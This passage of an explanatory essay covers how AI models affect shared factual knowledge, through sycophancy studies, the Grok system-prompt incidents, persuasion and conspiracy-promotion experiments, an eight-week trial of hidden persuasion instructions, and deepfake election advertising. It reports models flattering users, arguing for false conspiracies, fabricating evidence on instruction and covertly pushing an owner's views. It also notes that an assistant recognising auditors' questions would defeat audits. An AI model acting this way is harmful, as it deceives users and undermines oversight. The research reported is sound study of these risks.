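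*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the same process with equations for how a belief changes over time. In the model, when sycophantic feedback exceeds a critical strength, there are two stable interpretations, one of them delusional, and a user can switch suddenly from one to the other. This would explain why most heavy users come to no harm while a few change abruptly, though nobody has fitted such a model to real conversations.

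### What agreeable chatbots do to real people

Experiments with human participants support part of this account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers about conflicts between people. Participants who got the sycophantic answers became more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

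Evidence on politics is weaker. Rathje and colleagues' 2025 study is titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, but standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four polarised issues it covered, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Only models explicitly told to flatter or challenge the user sometimes shifted those attitudes. These experiments show the effect of making a chatbot more or less sycophantic, not the effect of using an ordinary chatbot compared with using none.

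Conlon and Schwardmann ran that comparison with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market, updating a belief on new evidence and deciding how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot first, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

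The extra-sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence than the ordinary one, but no divergence. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence was towards the truth. Participants also became more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn roughly how much flattery to expect and discount it, as the suspicious users do in the calculation above. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, and participants converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments.

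This is the best evidence against the fear that sycophancy drives people apart, but its tasks made a reassuring result more likely. Few people tie their identity to a portfolio, and one chat about one decision is far less exposure than the 100 rounds in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. A small number of users could also spiral while the average user benefits, and an average effect wouldn't reveal them.

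Competition could make assistants more sycophantic if users prefer them that way. An essay published by Heterodox Academy, an American group that promotes open debate in universities, warns that AI companies may chase engagement as social media platforms did. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred sycophantic responses, which gives companies a reason to make assistants sycophantic. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 models from 17 companies and saw no rise in sycophancy over time.

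### Choosing an assistant that agrees

Even if no assistant flattered its users, people could choose assistants that match their politics, much as they choose newspapers. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, has warned that users might seek out AI systems that reinforce their beliefs. Some of this sorting has already happened on X, where Republicans make a disproportionate share of the requests to Grok for fact-checks.

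In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo studied how partisan fact-checking chatbots affect their users. They built two chatbots on GPT 5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and wrote from a left-leaning viewpoint. The other relied on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and wrote from a right-leaning viewpoint. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in true and false political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. Participants used both chatbots in one experiment and chose which to use in the other.

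Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot seemed to hold opposing political views. Whether the user's and chatbot's politics matched made no difference for false headlines, but it mattered a little for true headlines that favoured the user's political opponents. For example, a conservative gained less trust in a true but liberal-friendly headline when the chatbot that confirmed it seemed liberal rather than conservative.

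This is reassuring about partisan tone and sources, but less so about partisan verdicts. He and colleagues had told both chatbots to include an independent fact-checker where possible, which probably kept their conclusions similar. Participants also adjusted their trust when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. If a company built an assistant to give false verdicts to its political side, some users would therefore probably believe them.

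An assistant could also challenge partisan expectations instead of confirming them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a member of either party and, regardless of party, either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with talking to an agreeing member of their own party, talking to an agreeing member of the other party reduced affective polarisation by 11%, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other side. Talking to a disagreeing member of their own party reduced it by 7%, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side.

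Participants kept their own positions but changed their estimates of other people's. After talking with a chatbot that played a political opponent who agreed with them, they estimated the gap between the two parties on the issue to be about a fifth smaller than before. What opponents believe is a matter of fact, and Americans often overestimate the gap. But the opponent was invented, so the smaller estimates were not necessarily more accurate. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when Kim and colleagues asked again at least a month later. Participants also found these conversations less satisfying, so a company that competes for users has little reason to offer them.

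### How common this is in ordinary use

Nobody has measured how often people's false beliefs grow firmer after they talk to an assistant. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models give sycophantic answers 50% to 70% of the time, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues report rates that range upward from near zero. Both sets of figures come from tests built to provoke sycophancy, and most everyday questions, such as how long to boil an egg, don't express a belief that a model could flatter.

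*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a British study, found that asking a chatbot about ordinary political questions, on average, strengthened belief in true information and weakened belief in misinformation as much as searching the web did. If sycophancy regularly confirmed people's political misconceptions, chatbots should have done worse than search. However, participants had presumably not spent months telling the chatbot about themselves, and the results of Jain and colleagues suggest that such familiarity affects sycophancy in some models.

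At the other extreme, a support group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by late 2025, and reporters had linked such cases to at least 14 deaths. That is a tiny number among a billion users, but it is certainly an undercount because it includes only cases serious enough for someone to report. A person who became slightly surer of a false belief about vaccines after six months of friendly conversations would not appear in any count.

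## Deliberate steering of beliefs through assistants

Nobody sets out to build a flatterer, but a company or a government can also change an assistant's answers on purpose.

### How Grok's answers changed

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a reply that did not mention baseball (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok's developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then published Grok's system prompts.

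In a similar incident in February, users who had Grok display its reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An xAI engineer blamed a new employee, and the company removed the instruction.

The July change, after which Grok praised Hitler, was company policy. Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Over the following holiday weekend, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. It withdrew the second instruction on Tuesday. In a later apology, reported in Engadget's *Grok team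 apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed outdated code that had made Grok too easily influenced by extremist posts on X. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. These explanations are compatible, since an instruction to be provocative would do more damage in a model that also copies the views of users and the posts it reads.

Less dramatic changes may matter more, because fewer people notice them. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

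The *New York Times* tried to measure the overall drift in Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from an academic survey under each system prompt that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Owners evidently cannot control a model's answers very precisely.

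System prompts are only one way to steer an assistant's answers. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. A company can also change a model's post-training or the websites it searches, and neither change would appear in a published system prompt.

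Outsiders can't easily tell whether an assistant's political lean is deliberate. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University had two models choose one candidate in each of almost 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian news report. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access, so its recommendations seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some requests to Grok.

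OpenAI objected that the test used its channel for developers, and that the ChatGPT app declines to tell people how to vote. The apps did decline at first, but Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts. Few voters will go to that trouble. If the same leanings affect milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, the beliefs of people who use rival assistants could diverge, even though each company gives all its users the same answer.

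### Government pressure

Governments can put pressure on every company at once. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard from February 2024 set out how to test models for this. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and another 500 that it may refuse no more than 5% of the time, including questions about China's political system and history. To satisfy the authorities, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers to many political questions rather than refuse them all.

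An American who distrusts Grok can ask Claude. In China, approved assistants are all subject to the same rules, so someone who compares two of them may mistake their agreement for confirmation. People could then widely agree on whatever the state wants them to believe, whether or not it is true.

The United States has used federal purchasing to influence AI developers. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should keep out of their models. The order does not cover what companies offer to the public, but a company may find it easier to change the model it sells to everybody than to maintain a separate version for the government.

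Few people would object to either principle as worded, but officials with political interests decide whether a model has violated them. An administration could use such an order to remove a real bias or to make a company soften an accurate but unwelcome answer. The company would have a financial reason to comply in both cases.

### How far one conversation can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of whether any of this changes what people believe. Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight for his simulation from it. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted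 nine minutes on average.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message written to persuade, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
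|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The last row is evidence against the theory that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to each of them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The draft-picking method is worrying because it raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political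 group would not need to control a leading AI company to have a persuasive chatbot, although it would still need to get people to talk to the chatbot.

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

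In one condition of the experiment, the researchers told a model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. False claims seem to be a by-product: a model under pressure to produce 25 supporting facts presumably runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones. Listeners can't tell the difference, so a persuader who doesn't care about accuracy has no incentive to be careful.

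*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a companion study in *Nature*, in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100. About a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which voters had presumably thought less about. Lin and colleagues also found that misleading claims did not make the chatbots substantially more persuasive (quoted in Olejnik, 2026, *Weaponising AI*).

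Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. If campaigns on both sides used such chatbots, voters on the right would therefore hear more false claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant than ordinary users. However, they were also taking part in a study with few distractions, which may have made them easier to persuade.

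### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Both of those studies measured opinions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides more important evidence about shared factual knowledge. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. They rated how likely it was to be true on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it, and rated it again. A separate check classed 91% of these theories as false.

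In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. They used the ordinary version in the second, and in the third they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested four newer models with an instruction that allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
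|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an accuracy instruction, the chatbot was not consistently more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth, but it had some advantage in producing large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. However, participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information. They also trusted AI slightly more afterward than those who heard the case against it.

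The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect. It used mostly true facts, selected or arranged to suggest something false, as the selective chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Checking each statement separately might therefore reveal no errors.

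Unlike the other new models, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most conversations when told to promote it, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions from a user. This resistance doesn't protect people from the developer, which could train it out. Whether a model can stay honest under pressure from its developer is a question partly for alignment research and partly for law.

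Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, a chatbot told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. It is encouraging that people changed their minds again, but the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what they had heard. Users misled by an assistant in private usually get no such correction.

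In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would publicly support the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publicly reject it rose by 22. After conversations that promoted the conspiracy, public support rose by at most 9 points. People seem to be more cautious about what they repeat than about what they privately believe. If that holds outside the experiment, false beliefs from an assistant will spread less from person to person than true ones, but others will also have fewer chances to notice and dispute them.

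### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that argued one side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes without knowing that its owner has given it a political goal.

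They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, on anything they liked:

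- 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs, taxes or automation.
- 1,106 people had an ordinary assistant throughout.
- 632 people had an ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

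Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The other 40% never encountered the topic, even though participants were paid to chat and the topic was chosen because it touches on so much of everyday life.

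The average effect of persuasion on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves them:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{effect on those exposed}$$

Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So the fact that many people never heard the argument explains only about a factor of two in the tenfold difference. The rest comes from how weak the exposure was for those who did hear it. The passages that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. People whose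 habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments, but they were no more persuaded.

The models could persuade people. When Velez and colleagues had other participants discuss basic income directly with the models, DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Users in the hidden group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people but lose more customers. The risk of losing customers restrains companies in a competitive market, but it would restrain a government much less if every available assistant had to promote the same views.

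The experiment covered only one policy, in three states, for eight weeks. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, but people may use an assistant for years. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up that would have measured how long any change lasted. They think more polarised issues would produce even smaller effects. They changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could retrain the model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive material.

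The evidence has a larger gap on factual beliefs. In the trial, the assistant slipped an opinion into conversations about something else. An owner who wants people to believe a falsehood could have the assistant give a false answer when they ask about the subject, as happened on a small scale when Grok named the greatest threat to civilisation. This would reach everyone who asks, without an awkward change of subject, and users with no view of the matter would have little reason to be suspicious. Nobody has run an eight-week trial of this, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

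### How often politics comes up

Suppose 5% of a population hold one conversation as persuasive as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The average shift across the whole population would be $0.05 \times 0.36 = 0.018$ standard deviations, and on a yes-or-no question like theirs, about one person in a hundred would change sides. This would not change the result of most elections, but it might change a very close one. The 5% who had the conversation would shift much more, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If they were parents of newborns and the subject was vaccination, the small national shift could still lead to a local outbreak.

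The 5% figure can be checked against *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which classified 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad and included tasks such as drafting a complaint to a public agency. Most of these users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority expressed an opinion. Americans' political messages briefly became more opinionated and emotional after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and came from people who used free public services or shared their chats, so they may not be typical.

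More recent figures for one assistant are similar. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Around 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Сизов reports a Pew finding that 8% of Americans use chatbots for election information.

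A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If someone has 80 conversations over eight weeks and each has a 3.9% chance of being political, the chance that at least one is political is $1 - 0.961^{80}$, or 96%. But this assumes that everyone is equally likely to discuss politics, and people differ too much for that. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the assistant brought up basic income in 3.4% of about 65 conversations per person. This happened at least once to 60% of people, but it would have happened to almost 90% if those conversations had been spread evenly. Some people must have heard the argument repeatedly while others never did. Political conversations in general are probably also spread unevenly, and people who often discuss politics tend to have the firmest views.

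People ask assistants about medicines, money and history all the time, so public indifference protects accuracy less on these subjects than it does on politics. A government or company that wanted to mislead the public about a drug would have far more opportunities than one that wanted to change votes.

### Compared with advertising and feeds

Political advertising is a useful benchmark because campaigns spend enormous sums on it for small effects. Vargiu and Nai put its effect on people's choice of candidate at less than one percentage point. Velez and colleagues describe the effect of their hidden persuasion as comparable to a campaign advertisement's effect on how favourably people view a candidate. A conversation can move a willing listener much further, but an advertisement also reaches people who aren't willing to listen. An advertisement with an effect of 0.03 standard deviations that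 reaches 80% of voters shifts the average by 0.024, while a conversation with an effect of 0.36 that only 5% of them have shifts it by 0.018.

Feeds have the same advantage. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, X's algorithm shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an assistant. The comparison is rough, because one study measured an index of views on current events and the other measured views on a single policy, and nobody has shown that X designed its algorithm to produce that shift. A plausible reason for the difference is that a feed can show people political posts whatever they came for. An assistant that did this would resemble Grok in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

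A social media platform looks like the better tool at present for an owner who wants to change opinions on a subject people are not asking about, while an assistant may be better for changing the answer to a question they already have. Musk owns both, and X combines them, because users ask Grok about posts that the algorithm has chosen for them. Assistants that start conversations themselves or deliver a daily news summary would also reduce social media's advantage. Velez and colleagues used those features to get more people to hear about basic income.

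In one respect, outsiders can check an assistant more easily than a social media feed, which differs for every user. An auditor can ask the assistant the same questions every week and publish any changes in its answers, as the *New York Times* did with Grok. Such audits work less well if the assistant treats users differently or recognises the auditor's questions.

### Warning people in advance

Users may be able to protect themselves to some extent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of fifteen other political topics. Some first read a few sentences warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes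 by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

People read this warning immediately before the conversation, so it was still fresh in their minds. A line of small print under every answer for a year might have much less effect. The topics also had reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

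It is also unclear whether a warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. General trust in AI did not fall significantly in their experiments, which is a good sign, but every chatbot was arguing a side, so the experiments could not show whether warned users would still accept an honest correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions without making anything up, and it was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. An owner who is caught steering an assistant may therefore also weaken its ability to correct false beliefs, particularly among people who dislike that owner's politics.

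## Fabricated images, articles and accounts

Someone who never opens an assistant can still come across AI-generated material every day, because people use the same models to produce posts, pictures, videos and invented people for social media. This material enters the same feeds as everything else, under the same ranking. It could harm shared factual knowledge in three ways:

- People believe something false, for example that a candidate gave a speech that never took place.
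- People disbelieve something true because it might be fake. Anyone caught on camera can encourage that doubt, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". NAB Amplify traces the term to an academic paper from 2018.
- People get a false impression of what most others think, because some of the others are software.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns used generated video on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 cycle, it first reported at least $80 million, more than a thousand times as much (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The group's October count was $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137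 million on AI-made ads*), and a figure from after the election was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

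The Wesleyan counts are too low because the researchers can include only advertisements that carry an AI disclaimer or that journalists, an advertising tracker or their own staff have identified. More than 70% of the videos in the October count had no disclaimer. No federal law requires one, although at least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to the polling website FiftyPlusOne. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending in October.

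Total ad spending in these elections had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so even $187 million is under 3% of it. The AI total also includes harmless uses, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage.

The most disputed advertisements depict a real opponent. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out old social media posts that PolitiFact confirms were really his. The Express Tribune (2026) describes the video's "AI-generated" label as easy to miss. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an advertisement in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and talks about God and gender, a monologue Rogelberg calls fabricated. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your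 eyes lie to you* (2026), a Paxton advertisement on the same themes combined real statements by Talarico, sometimes out of context.

Campaigns have long quoted opponents out of context, usually with a narrator. Generated footage also gives viewers the impression that they watched the opponent say the words. A viewer may come away with a roughly correct idea of what Talarico once wrote, but a false memory of seeing him say it.

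In a field report on AI in the midterms, Harvard's Ash Center looked for cases where such material had misled many voters. As of late October, it had found "no standout stories" of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters, as Kotran quotes it. (A deepfake is generated or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't.) Kotran concedes this despite having earlier predicted that deepfakes would cause a cascade of crises.

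The finding is good evidence against a dramatic deception, but a small effect spread over 220 advertisements would not produce a standout story. The report was also published too early to cover the last days of the campaign. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists last-minute fakes among the main dangers, because an invented event is hard to debunk before people vote.

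### Whether people can spot a fake

People are poor at recognising generated media by looking at it. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on the subject in 2024 and found that participants were right about 56% of the time, not reliably better than chance. Image and video generators have improved since then. The participants also knew they were taking a test, while someone scrolling through a feed may never ask whether a picture is real.

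*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were on average good at telling true news from false. Readers can judge a news story by its plausibility and its publisher, but a well-made fake photograph of a plausible event offers few clues.

Chatbots have a similar weakness. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on election falsehoods between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the media themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Most of the errors on Full Fact's list also involved pictures or videos.

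Assistants are much more helpful with practical questions about voting than with fake videos of candidates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which chatbots and AI Overviews were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A voter who sees a post claiming that the polling date has changed can therefore usually get a correct answer from an assistant, though an error rate of 5% to 8% is high when a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote.

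Fakes can do harm without changing any votes. During Canada's 2025 election, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues identified over 40 Facebook pages that ran AI-generated advertisements disguised as news (*Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*). Many of the advertisements the researchers saw imitated broadcasters such as the CBC and promoted fraudulent investments. Meta bans news content from its platforms in Canada, so users saw imitations of the CBC on a site where the real CBC could not post. Fraudsters faked newspaper pages long before AI, but they can now also fake a newsreader and a studio at little cost.

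### Doubt about real footage

In August 2024 a false claim spread online that Kamala Harris's campaign had faked a photograph of a large crowd at an airport. The supposed evidence was that the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Thousands of people were there, and journalists took their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024).

Some of this doubt is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows why it could increase disagreement. Suppose a video appears to show a politician taking a bribe. Before seeing it, a voter who distrusted the politician thought it 90% likely that the politician took bribes, while a supporter thought it 10% likely. If fakes are rare, such a video might be 100 times as likely to appear when the politician is guilty as when they are innocent, so each voter multiplies their odds of guilt by 100. If anyone can make a convincing fake,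 the factor might be only 5.

| | Before the video | After it, if fakes are rare | After it, if fakes are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who distrusts the politician | 90% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Supporter | 10% | 92% | 36% |
| Gap between them | 80 points | 8 points | 62 points |

The factors are invented, but the pattern is general. Strong evidence overrides people's starting beliefs and brings them closer to agreement, while weak evidence leaves their beliefs roughly unchanged. In this example, the possibility of a fake is enough to stop a genuine video from settling the argument, even if nobody believes a fake.

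Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the evidence was a written report, and did better than apologising or saying nothing. It was largely ineffective when the evidence was video. But the researchers ran these experiments before convincing generated video was widely available, and people may have trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake.

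Warnings can make the doubt worse. In two experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, and made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand found that a warning about persuasive chatbots reduced persuasion without significantly lowering trust in AI. People can examine a chatbot's argument once they are warned to be wary of it, but a deepfake warning covers video in general and gives them little help in deciding which videos to reject.

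Many people already doubt the news too much. In an analysis that Simon and Altay cite, people erred towards rejecting true news rather than accepting false news. Public alarm may add to the problem. FiftyPlusOne cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The Daily Beast cites a 2023 report that deepfakes were uncommon early in the war in Gaza, but that the idea of them still undermined trust in coverage.

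Election officials worry more about losing public trust than about any single fake. According to Bode and Groome, they regard that trust as their most valuable asset, and surveys show they fear AI-generated content will erode it. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude that they don't know what to believe and so won't believe anything.

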